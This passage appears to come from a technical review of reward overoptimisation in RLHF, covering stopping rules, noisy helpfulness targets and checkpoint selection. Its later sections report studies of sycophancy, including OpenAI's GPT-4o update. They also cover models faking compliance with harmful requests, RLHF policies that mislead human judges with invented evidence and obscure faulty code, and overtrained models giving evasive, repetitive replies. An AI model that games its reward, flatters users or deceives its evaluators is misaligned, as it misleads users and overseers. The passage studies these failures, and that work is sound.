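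This took twice as many steps as one ordinary run, but far fewer than ten runs plus a final one, and the quality was strong. The search sometimes settled on a local peak, and in one run the policy passed undetected through a region of high quality between measurements. The researchers warn that the range of reachable thresholds was small, so the first guesses had a fair chance of being good. All their methods need some access to true quality, which they list as a weakness.

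### With a learned reward model

METEOR is a fixed formula and the intent score comes from a simple classifier, so neither closely resembles a reward model trained on preferences. Dai and colleagues tested the method in a setting closer to RLHF. Their gold model had 8 billion parameters, the proxies had between 774 million and 2.7 billion, and the policy was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model. They ran PPO several times, recorded the proxy reward at which the gold score began to fall in each run, and used the lowest of these values as the threshold.

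The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, as designed, but the gold reward kept changing. Response lengths also varied unpredictably, more than with any other method compared. The researchers conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to define a safe threshold.

The three-answer example suggests one reason. At $\beta = 1$ the policy has an average proxy reward of 0.95 and gives the good answer 66% of the time. A policy that gives B 68% of the time and C 32% of the time has the same average reward but never gives the good answer. The first policy is only 0.24 nats from the starting model and the second is about 1.3, so minimising KL distance should favour the first. This depends on the training algorithm coming close to the exact solution, which PPO may not do in a short run.

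This comparison isn't conclusive, because the team was promoting a rival method and changed how the program limits the multipliers, since its runs had few updates. The rival method penalises tokens that are implausible given the reward model's training data, and with it the proxy and gold rewards both rose throughout. Still, the test is closer to real RLHF than the original experiments, and its result is a good reason not to rely on holding the proxy reward at a fixed level.

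Some of the instability comes from adjusting the policy and the multipliers at the same time. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a very simple problem. In its smallest version, one side changes $x$ to raise the product $xy$ while the other changes $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x = y = 0$, but simultaneous updates spiral slowly away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per update, or 64% after 100 updates.

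Standard theory guarantees that the average over all updates approaches the solution in well-behaved problems, but a developer releases only one checkpoint. To address this, Li and colleagues base each update on a prediction of the next one. They prove that the final policy then converges to the solution if it can be any probability distribution over responses, and to a point near the solution if it is limited to distributions that a given model can represent.

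Constrained RLHF of this later kind usually sets minimum levels for objectives such as safety and continues to maximise helpfulness. These minimums don't limit how far the policy can overoptimise the helpfulness reward, so they can't replace a stopping rule for that reward.

### A rule based on the slope

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from the slope of the proxy reward instead of its level. The rule doesn't need a fixed reference score, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the difference between two checkpoints. It does need an assumption about how wrong the proxy can be.

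The researchers studied small decision processes, in which a policy moves between a limited number of states. They described each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a flat-sided shape. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two disagree.

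An invented two-dimensional example shows how the true reward can fall while the proxy reward rises. The proxy's arrow is $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ and the true reward's is $(1,\ -0.2)$, about 48 degrees apart. The policy starts at $(0, 0)$, and the shape has a wall at $x = 1$ that ends at $y = 2$. Training moves the policy along the proxy's arrow until it hits the wall at $(1,\ 0.75)$, where the proxy reward is 1.25 and the true reward is 0.85. The policy can't go further right, so it slides up the wall to $(1, 2)$. The proxy reward rises to 2, but the true reward falls to 0.6.

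The stopping rule, which the paper calls Corollary 1, ends training at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert.$$

Here $J$ is the expected proxy reward, $\eta_i$ is the point that describes policy $\pi_i$, and $\lVert R \rVert$ is the length of the proxy reward vector, counting only directions in which policies can move. $\theta$ is an assumed upper bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved.

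In the example, the proxy's arrow has length 1, and the policy gains 1 per unit of distance on the way to the wall and 0.6 along it. With $\theta$ at 48 degrees, $\sin\theta$ is about 0.75, so the rule stops training at the wall, just before the decline. With $\theta$ at 30 degrees, $\sin\theta$ is 0.5, so training continues. Continuing would be correct if the true reward were within 30 degrees of the proxy, because every such reward keeps rising along the wall.

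If the gain per unit of distance only decreases during training, the rule also picks the checkpoint with the highest worst-case true reward. A checkpoint's worst case is the lowest reward it could have under any reward function of a given size within $\theta$ of the proxy.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grid mazes, tree-shaped tasks and randomly generated processes with up to 512 states. They created proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward in different proportions. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it.

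However, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task, because it stops training as soon as any reward function within $\theta$ could start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The researchers recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. Setting $\theta$ too low removes the guarantee and can lead to a result as bad as with no rule, while setting it too high only stops training sooner.

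### From small tasks to language models

The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated their proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often RLHF runs decline. A random blend doesn't resemble a reward model that has learned, for example, to favour long answers.

The rule is even harder to apply to a language model, because its geometry gives equal weight to every possible response, including gibberish that no policy would write. Suppose each whole response is one action, and training moves a policy from $N$ equally likely responses to $N$ different ones. The policy moves a distance of only $\sqrt{2/N}$, so the gain per unit of distance grows with $\sqrt{N}$. But the length of the proxy's arrow grows with the square root of the number of all possible strings, which is vastly larger than $N$. The rule would therefore stop training at the first step unless $\theta$ were extremely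 small.

Replacing this distance with KL distance avoids the gibberish but loses the guarantee. Along the path of penalised optima, the proxy reward gained per nat of KL distance always equals $\beta$, so stopping when this gain falls below a threshold amounts to choosing $\beta$.

The bound on the angle is also hard to obtain. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward. For a language model, experts would probably judge responses from the starting model, which rarely include the kinds of responses that exploit the reward later in training. The estimate would then tend to be too low, and the guarantee fails when the angle is underestimated.

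### Flattening the score

A developer can also change the reward so that very high scores stop paying. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, includes bounding and reshaping the reward among the ways to limit overoptimisation. One such transformation replaces the score $r$ with

$$u(r) = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This is the logarithm of the predicted probability that annotators prefer the response to the reference. Its slope is $\sigma(r_{\text{ref}} - r)$, so an extra point of score is worth about 0.95 for a response 3 points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.05 for a response 3 points above. The result is a soft threshold for each response, whereas the rules above put a threshold on the average. Huge scores on some prompts can no longer make up for poor ones elsewhere.

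In the three-answer example, with A's score of 1 as the reference, C's advantage over A shrinks from 2 points to 0.57, while A's advantage over B shrinks only from 1 to 0.62. The share of good answers now peaks at 79% instead of 66%, but it still falls eventually because C has the highest score.

A hard cap that counts every score above 1 as 1 would prevent the fall in this example, and the share of good answers would approach 98%. But it would also remove any incentive to prefer an excellent answer to a good one. Choosing the reference level therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing a threshold, and a developer still needs measurements of true quality to choose it well.

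The training algorithm can undo the flattening if it divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, as DeepSeek's version of GRPO does. Suppose four responses score 3, 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference. After the transformation, their rewards differ by less than 0.05, so they should barely affect the policy. But the division gives them advantages from −1.6 to 0.9, nearly as wide a range as the −1.3 to 1.3 that the original scores would give. A team that uses a soft threshold with this algorithm should leave out the division.

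## How is a helpfulness target set, and how does measurement noise mislead it?

The training reward doesn't show when true quality peaks, so a developer can measure helpfulness separately and stop once it reaches a target. But each measurement is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, so a policy just below the target will probably pass by luck if the developer keeps checking it.

### The parts of a target rule

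The developer has to choose what to measure, and even a common choice, the win rate, needs a rule for ties. Llama 2, for example, won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%. Its win rate is 36% if ties count as losses, 52% if each tie counts as half a win, and 53% if the developer ignores ties. Whether it meets a 50% target therefore depends on the tie rule, which many reports omit.

The meaning of the threshold depends on the comparison model. Against the starting model, every run begins at a 50% win rate, so reaching a 60% target requires a definite improvement. Against a much stronger model, the run might begin at 20%, and 60% might be out of reach.

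Helpfulness can be measured with human raters, another language model or a benchmark with fixed answers. Human raters are the most like real users, but they are slow and expensive. A model can compare thousands of responses cheaply. A benchmark score is easy to reproduce but usually covers only a small part of helpfulness.

Judges also make errors, and random errors pull every win rate towards 50%. Suppose a model judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs and is equally likely to err whichever response is better. A policy that people prefer 60% of the time then scores only 56%, and would need a true win rate of 67% to score 60%. A threshold chosen for one judge is therefore wrong for a judge with a different error rate. Systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers, are worse, because testing more prompts won't reveal them.

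The evaluation prompts should resemble what users will ask, and the policy should not have trained on them. The developer also sets how many update steps to run between evaluations, how many consecutive passes the rule requires, and the run's minimum and maximum length.

### A target rule in practice

Published target rules with all these parts are rare. *RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) describes one, used in training a customer-support model for a bank. The reward came from fixed rules and a model judge instead of human preferences, so this is a comparison and not an example of RLHF. The support model practised against a second model, which played customers and learned to mislead it. After each match, the target rule determined whether training stopped. If training continued, one of the models trained on transcripts of its recent failures, mixed with some successes.

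| Part of the rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Property | Support model's win rate against the customer model |
| Prompts | 180 conversations per match, covering ten scenarios |
| Threshold | At least 60% |
| Passes in a row | Two |
| Stability condition | Win rate within 5 points of the previous match |
| Minimum and maximum | Three and eight matches |

The win rates in the first five matches were 59%, 68%, 56%, 64% and 62%. The rule ended training after the fifth match because the last two results were above 60% and only 2 points apart. But the researchers report a standard deviation of 8 points for each match and warn that differences below about 10 points should be read only as showing direction. Those two results exceeded the threshold by only 4 and 2 points, so they are weak evidence that the true win rate was above 60%.

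The stability condition was no more reliable. If 8 points is the typical error of each reported win rate, two matches by an unchanged model would give win rates within 5 points of each other only about a third of the time. Passing therefore depended largely on luck, whether or not the model had stabilised.

The win rate also depended on the opponent. The same version of the support model won 68% against the original customer model and 56% after the customer model had trained further, although some of that drop may be noise. Narayanan and colleagues say they chose the thresholds "pragmatically" and leave a systematic comparison of settings to future work. The final model met a strict standard on half of 12 separate test scenarios, while the initial model met it on a quarter. Training evidently helped, but 12 scenarios are too few to show whether the fifth match was the right place to stop.

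### Passing by luck

A policy with a true win rate of 58% should fail a 60% target. On $n$ fresh prompts, its measured win rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{500}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

if $n$ is 500. The target is then 0.9 standard errors above the true value. By the usual bell-curve approximation, the policy passes about 18% of the time.

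An 18% error rate may be tolerable for a single test, but a developer using a stopping rule tests repeatedly and stops training at the first pass. If training has stalled at 58% and the developer runs 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one pass is $1 - 0.82^{20}$, or about 98%. After a pass, the developer stops training and wrongly reports that the policy has reached 60%.

Requiring several passes in a row makes this much less likely, but it also delays stopping when a policy really has reached the target. The table compares the stalled policy with one whose true win rate is 62%, again using 500 fresh prompts per check.

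| Passes required in a row | Chance that the 58% policy passes within 20 checks | Average wait for the 62% policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.2 checks |
| 2 | 43% | 2.7 checks |
| 3 | 9% | 4.5 checks |

A policy at exactly 60% passes half its checks, so it needs 6 checks on average to get two passes in a row and 14 to get three. If the policy may have got worse during the wait, the developer can keep the checkpoint from the first of the consecutive passes.

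A stalled policy is the worst case, because a lucky pass only ends the run early if the true win rate is still rising. Suppose the true win rate climbs by 1 point between checks and the rule requires a single pass. The run then has about a 52% chance of stopping before the true win rate reaches 60%, but the average true win rate at the stopping point is still 59.3%. If the developer evaluates the same run twice as often, so that the policy gains only half a point between checks, the chance of stopping too soon rises to about 83% and the average true win rate at the stopping point falls to 58.4%. Frequent evaluation therefore requires either more prompts per check or a stricter rule.

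### Fresh prompts or the same prompts

These calculations assume new prompts at every check, but developers usually reuse a fixed set. The luck in a measured win rate has two sources. Some prompts suit the policy better than others, and the responses and verdicts also vary from one attempt to the next. If $p_i$ is the policy's chance of winning on prompt $i$, the total variance per prompt splits into

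$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big].$$

The variation between prompts is the $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ term. With a fixed set, its effect is the same at every check, while the rest of the luck changes each time. For the policy stalled at 58%, the chances of passing within 20 checks become:

| Share of the variance that comes from the choice of prompts | At least one pass | Two passes in a row |
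|---|---|---|
| None, or fresh prompts each time | 98% | 43% |
| Half | 70% | 35% |
| All | 18% | 18% |

Reusing prompts makes a false stop less likely in this example because the policy has fewer chances to pass by luck. But it also weakens the protection gained by requiring consecutive passes. In the last row, a policy that passes once will pass every time, so 20 passes in a row are no stronger evidence than one. If the prompt set happens to suit the policy, the measured win rate stays too high throughout the run.

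A fixed set is still better for comparing checkpoints, because they all face the same easy and hard prompts. Suppose two checkpoints with nearly equal win rates get different verdicts on 10% of 500 shared prompts. The standard error of the difference between their win rates is then about 1.4 points, compared with about 3.1 points if each were tested on its own 500 prompts.

Measurement noise misleads developers more when they use the same evaluation set to make many decisions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. No weights changed, so this is not RLHF, but the selection problem is similar. When the set had 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on 600 separate questions. The gap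 was 1 to 5 points when the set had 256 questions.

### The best of many checkpoints

A developer who saves 20 checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest measured win rate tends to overestimate how good it is. Even if all 20 are equally good, their measured win rates differ by chance, and the highest is usually above the true rate. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of three measurements is on average 0.85 standard errors above the true rate, and the highest of 20 is 1.9 standard errors above it. With 500 prompts per checkpoint, 1.9 standard errors is about 4 points, so a policy with a true win rate of 58% appears to have reached 62%.

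Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described this effect in business decisions, where people choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed by the result. Even when each estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option will be too high on average. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the best option then needs less luck to get the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this decrease in a correction to some of the paper's figures.

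Hu and Tang derive a formula that separates the real gain from luck. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, $e$ the standard deviation of the independent measurement errors and $\kappa$ the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. Compared with the average candidate, the one that scores highest has

$$\text{real advantage} = \frac{\kappa s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}, \qquad \text{overstatement} = \frac{\kappa e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

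For 20 checkpoints with a measurement error of 2.2 points, this gives:

| Spread in true win rates ($s$) | Measured advantage of the winner | Real advantage | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.1 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 2 points | 5.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 points | 8.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 |

Picking the best checkpoint is therefore worthwhile when checkpoints differ a lot, even though its score is still too high. The formula predicts what share of the winner's measured advantage is real, assuming that both quality and error follow bell curves. In Hu and Tang's experiments, its predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average. With 16 questions, the real share ranged from 1% to 51%.

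A checkpoint chosen for its high score can have almost no real advantage over the last one. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) examined 75 supervised runs on maths and common-sense questions, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints. They chose the most accurate checkpoint in each run on half of the test questions and compared it with the run's last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on that half but 0.05 points better on the other half, where the confidence interval included zero.

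This result means that a gain of a point or two on the prompts used to choose a checkpoint may be entirely luck. It isn't a reason to keep the last checkpoint of an RLHF run, because overoptimisation may have made it much worse than earlier ones.

Publishing only the best of several results has the same effect. *Chatbot Arena* ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a few providers test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points, which on the site's Elo-style scale is equivalent to winning 64% of comparisons instead of 50%.

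Part of such a gain could come from choosing a version that is really better. But the researchers also submitted several private versions to the real site and found an advantage even when the underlying models were identical. Developers make the same mistake on a smaller scale when they report the best checkpoint's win rate on the same evaluation set they used to choose it.

### Selection sets of 16 and 600 questions

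How reliably a developer can choose the best checkpoint depends heavily on the size of the selection set. *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026), which did not use human preferences as the reward, trained a model to work in a team with other models. It scored the policy every three steps on 16 development questions, with one attempt at each. For questions marked right or wrong, a score from 16 attempts has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points. If one checkpoint has a true accuracy of 60% and another 50%, the better one fails to score higher about a third of the time.

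Training stopped after 25 evaluations in a row without a better score, or after 100 steps, whichever came first. Since 100 steps allowed only 33 evaluations, early stopping could happen only if the best score came within the first 24 steps. If all 33 checkpoints had a true accuracy of 50% and independent measurement errors, the highest score would have been about 75% on average.

The published results don't contain this error, because the researchers tested the chosen checkpoint on a separate test set of 99 to 613 questions, depending on the task. Their method still improved the team's performance in every setting they tested. However, the development set was so small that they may have missed a better checkpoint.

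In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to understand implied meaning and chose among checkpoints from every step. They wrote down a fixed selection procedure that used 100 questions in each of six categories, none of which appeared in the training data or the final benchmarks. Every checkpoint of a model answered the same questions, and the researchers broke ties by keeping the later checkpoint. With 600 questions, the standard error is at most 2 points, so a checkpoint that is 10 points better will almost always score higher.

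The larger set does not correct the judge's mistakes. Park and colleagues used the same judge that supplied the training reward, and it agreed with human verdicts on 80 of 100 examples. A policy that learned to exploit this judge would also have scored well on the selection set. Their separate benchmarks are better evidence of a real improvement.

### What more reliable measurement costs

Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. To cut the 58% policy's chance of passing a single check from 18% to 1%, a developer needs about 3,300 prompts instead of 500. Twenty such checks would require 66,000 judgements and would still have an 18% chance of producing at least one false pass.

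The developer can use fewer judgements by screening with the small set and confirming with a large, fresh one. When the policy passes on 500 prompts, the developer tests it on 3,300 new ones and stops only if it passes again. For the policy stalled at 58%, 20 rounds of screening would lead to between three and four confirmation tests on average. That takes about 22,000 judgements, and the chance of a false stop falls below 4%. A policy at 62% would still pass 99% of its confirmation tests. The developer needs a new confirmation set after each failure, because repeated attempts on the same set would again favour policies that happen to suit it.

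The chosen checkpoint also needs a final test on examples that weren't used to choose it. Tian, Tang and Wu did this in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), where a model learned to write programs that reproduce images. They used 150 of their 1,095 examples to choose the checkpoint and study its behaviour, and the other 945 for the final results.

Testing on unused questions removes the selection bias, but the result is still noisy if there are few questions. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average overstatement of the gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. With a set that small, a developer could easily mistake a 3-point improvement for a decline.

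Selecting checkpoints on more data has a smaller benefit. In the maths runs that Chang, Zhang and Wu studied, choosing by accuracy on 305 to 313 validation examples instead of 32 improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by 0.32 points. In their common-sense runs, increasing the number from 32 to 1,024 added 0.87 points. Neither larger set produced a clear gain over keeping the last checkpoint.

Developers can also adjust the measured result instead of collecting more data. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards what the developer expected before measuring. If the true spread between checkpoints is 2 points and the error is 2.2, about 45% of the winner's measured advantage over the average is real, so a measured advantage of 5 points becomes an estimated 2.3. However, the developer has to estimate the true spread from the same noisy scores. When Hu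 and Tang did this with 16 questions, the adjusted estimates were within 0.6 points of the truth on average, compared with 5 points before adjustment. The correction was still imprecise for any single run.

### Tests that allow repeated looking

An ordinary statistical test guarantees a certain error rate if the developer looks at the results once, after a planned number of observations. *Anytime-valid* tests guarantee it however often the developer looks. Such a test can be built as a series of bets.

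Hu and Tang examined a test of this kind, called PACE, for deciding whether a new version of a system is better than the current one. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and uses only questions on which the two versions get different verdicts. Each question is a bet of half the money on the new version, so the total grows by half if the new version wins and shrinks by half if it loses. If the versions are equally good, the expected amount stays at one, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units can't exceed 5%. With a higher chance, the cases that reached 20 would be enough to push the average above one. The developer can therefore check the total after every question and accept the new version as soon as it reaches 20.

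The same idea works for a 60% target if a winning bet pays two units for every three staked. At those odds, the bets break even on average if the policy's true win rate is 60%, and make money in the long run only if it is higher. The closer the true win rate is to the target, the longer the test takes to confirm that the policy exceeds it. With the best possible stakes, reaching 20 units takes roughly 140 prompts at a true win rate of 70%, 570 at 65% and 3,600 at 62%.

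Training changes the policy between checks. If the developer carries the money over from one check to the next, reaching 20 units shows that the win rate was above 60% at some check, but not necessarily the latest. Early losses from a weaker policy would also use up nearly all the money. Resetting the money at each check solves both problems, but gives the policy another chance to pass by luck. With 20 planned checks, the developer can divide the 5% allowance equally and require 400 units at each one. An ordinary test with 500 prompts and the same allowance per check would require a measured win rate of about 66% to show that the true rate is above 60%.

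The guarantee also depends on fresh prompts and a policy chosen before the test, so it is lost if questions are reused or the policy is first picked as the best of several candidates. In Hu and Tang's experiments, none of the stricter acceptance rules tested, including PACE, reliably produced a better final result than keeping whatever scored higher. Such tests can prevent false claims of progress, but they don't help training find a better policy.

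### When the policy never reaches the target

A target may also be higher than the policy can reach. The developer may have chosen an ambitious comparison model, or the reward model may be too weak to train the policy to that level. If the true win rate peaks at 57%, training toward a 60% target continues past the best checkpoint.

Noise makes an unrealistic target harder to notice. A policy that stays at 57% for 20 independent checks has an 84% chance of passing at least once. If it passes, the developer would conclude that the target was realistic and that the policy took a while to reach it. A stricter rule makes a false pass less likely, but the run may continue until overoptimisation has done serious damage. Rules that detect a decline can help, but they also rely on noisy measurements.

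A target rule therefore needs a step cap as a backstop. The cap also fixes the number of checks in advance, which the developer needs to calculate the chance of a false pass. For example, a cap of 1,000 steps with an evaluation every 50 steps allows 20 checks.

If no checkpoint passes before the cap, the developer can use the selection set to choose the best saved checkpoint, which may not be the last. The developer can then measure it on fresh prompts and decide whether a true win rate of, say, 57% is good enough to release. Retesting the same checkpoints until one scores 60% would bring back the false passes that the cap was meant to limit.

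## What can go wrong in a model that has met its target?

Even if a developer measures helpfulness precisely enough to rule out luck, a policy that wins 60% of its comparisons may be the wrong model to release. Training may have damaged something nobody measured, or taught the policy to persuade the judge without doing better work. The policy may also behave differently when nobody is testing it.

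### Harmless replies that all sound alike

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic to be helpful and harmless. People compared responses for helpfulness, and a language model compared pairs of responses for harmlessness using 16 written principles, one of which was to choose what a wise and friendly person would say. The researchers trained a reward model on both sets of comparisons, then used it for reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

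The team found that these policies, when over-trained, could become too harsh with users who sent harmful prompts, or add the same comforting phrases to most replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy clearly rejected the idea, then assured the user of their worth and offered to listen.

A target for harmlessness would not expose this habit, because each reply is harmless by itself. The fault appears only when someone reads many replies and notices that they are alike, so a judge who compares one pair of responses at a time can't see it.

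The team changed the reward in response. It rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory replies and used all 16 to produce labels. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it was almost always nearly certain of its choice, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The team therefore kept the label probabilities between 40% and 60%, which helped. The researchers mostly report their impression, from reading the replies, of how these changes affected them.

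The same project shows how two reasonable measures of harmlessness can give opposite results for the same run. Anthropic had earlier asked its workers to pick the more harmless response, which probably favoured evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, it told workers to prefer harmless responses that explained the problem over those that avoided it. By this standard, the ordinary RLHF model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness got worse late in its run. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had become more evasive. But a separate model that rated harm from 0 to 4 scored the same policy as less and less harmful. A developer with a target on that scale would have seen steady progress while the workers' opinion of the responses fell.

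### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

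Before the launch, the model did well on the company's test datasets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the launch process did not include a test for it. The company launched the model because of the good test results and user feedback, and later called this the wrong decision.

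The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the metrics OpenAI lists for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. A policy that had learned to win approval would do well on both the reward and the ratings, no matter how many users took part.

The company blames the mix of rewards and doesn't discuss the number of update steps, so this case isn't evidence that the run was too long. An earlier checkpoint might have been just as sycophantic.

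### Sycophancy and the amount of training

The idea that some traits change with the amount of RLHF goes back at least to Perez and colleagues (2022). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite that work among the studies in which sycophancy increased with model size, and add that it often becomes stronger after preference training. But they consider most of the evidence observational. It doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm.

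They therefore work out when optimising a fixed reward must increase sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $p$ be the starting model's probability of agreeing with it. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with penalty strength $\beta$, this probability changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)}{Z}.$$

Here $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the starting model's agreeing responses, $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over its responses that correct the user, and $Z$ is the average over all of these responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $m_{\text{correct}}$.

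With a strong penalty, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. As the penalty weakens, the exponential gives increasing weight to the highest-scoring responses, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can reverse the result. The earlier three-answer example shows this if answer A corrects the user, B agrees flatly and C agrees with lavish praise. The starting model agrees 50.5% of the time. Its agreeing responses score 0.06 on average, compared with 1 for A, so light training reduces agreement to 34% at $\beta = 1$. As the penalty weakens further, C becomes much more likely, and agreement rises to 55% at $\beta = 1/2$ and 89% at $\beta = 1/3$.

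A developer who tested this policy for sycophancy early in the run would have concluded that training was reducing it. A test result is evidence about the checkpoint tested, so the developer needs to repeat the test on the version that will be released.

When the starting model almost always corrects the user, the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and training has little to amplify. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that the reward often favoured agreement, and that this changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They trace the preference for agreement to the human comparisons from which the reward model learned, rather than to optimisation.

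Other undesirable traits may not follow the same course. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines faking, in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but deliberately gives a useless answer. Across six public checkpoints from two model families, faking was slightly less common after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone, but the difference was well within chance. The comparison is small and covers finished models, so it can't rule out a change during a long RLHF run. But it is a reason not to assume that preference training makes every form of dishonesty worse.

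### A judge who approves of wrong answers

A policy can also raise its approval rating by making its mistakes harder to spot. Suppose a policy answers half of its questions correctly, and judges approve 80% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is 62.5%. If the policy learns to argue more convincingly and the judges then approve 70% of its wrong answers, its overall approval rate rises to 75%, which passes a 70% target even though half of its answers are still wrong.

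In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with human judges. One policy, with 7 billion parameters, answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its answers. They trained it with PPO against two reward models, one trained on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena and the other on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind. A second policy wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

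The team then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and didn't know whether the policy had produced the work before or after training. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the judges' mistakes as well as the policy's.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that judges approved |
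|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The figures in the last column cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain them. Laziness can't explain them either, since the judges spent as long on the trained policy's outputs as on the others. The trained policy invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the judges wrote.

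These results are strong evidence that a policy trained this way can mislead people, but much weaker evidence about normal RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and report serious flaws. The software cut the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. According to a GPT-4o comparison of the full and shortened versions, 86% to 88% of the questions no longer had enough text to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The policy couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so training could reward little except persuasive argument.

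Chandna and colleagues restored the passages for both models, switched to a newer policy that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They tested only the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. For the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun the training.

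Wen's team defends its design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, pointing out that many developers truncate their inputs and that real evaluators don't have time to check a long source either. The second point matters for helpfulness targets because judges who can't check an answer, for whatever reason, will reward one that sounds right. But the size of the effect in the table comes from a setup in which the policy could rarely find the right answer, so a developer shouldn't expect the same numbers from a policy that can.

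### Paying a policy to persuade

A more recent experiment, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), produced a similar result without those flaws. It used records of historical trials at London's Old Bailey. The policy played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and had three turns to convince a juror. Its reward was essentially the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. The experiment is a comparison rather than an example of RLHF, because it rewarded persuasion directly and the juror was a language model.

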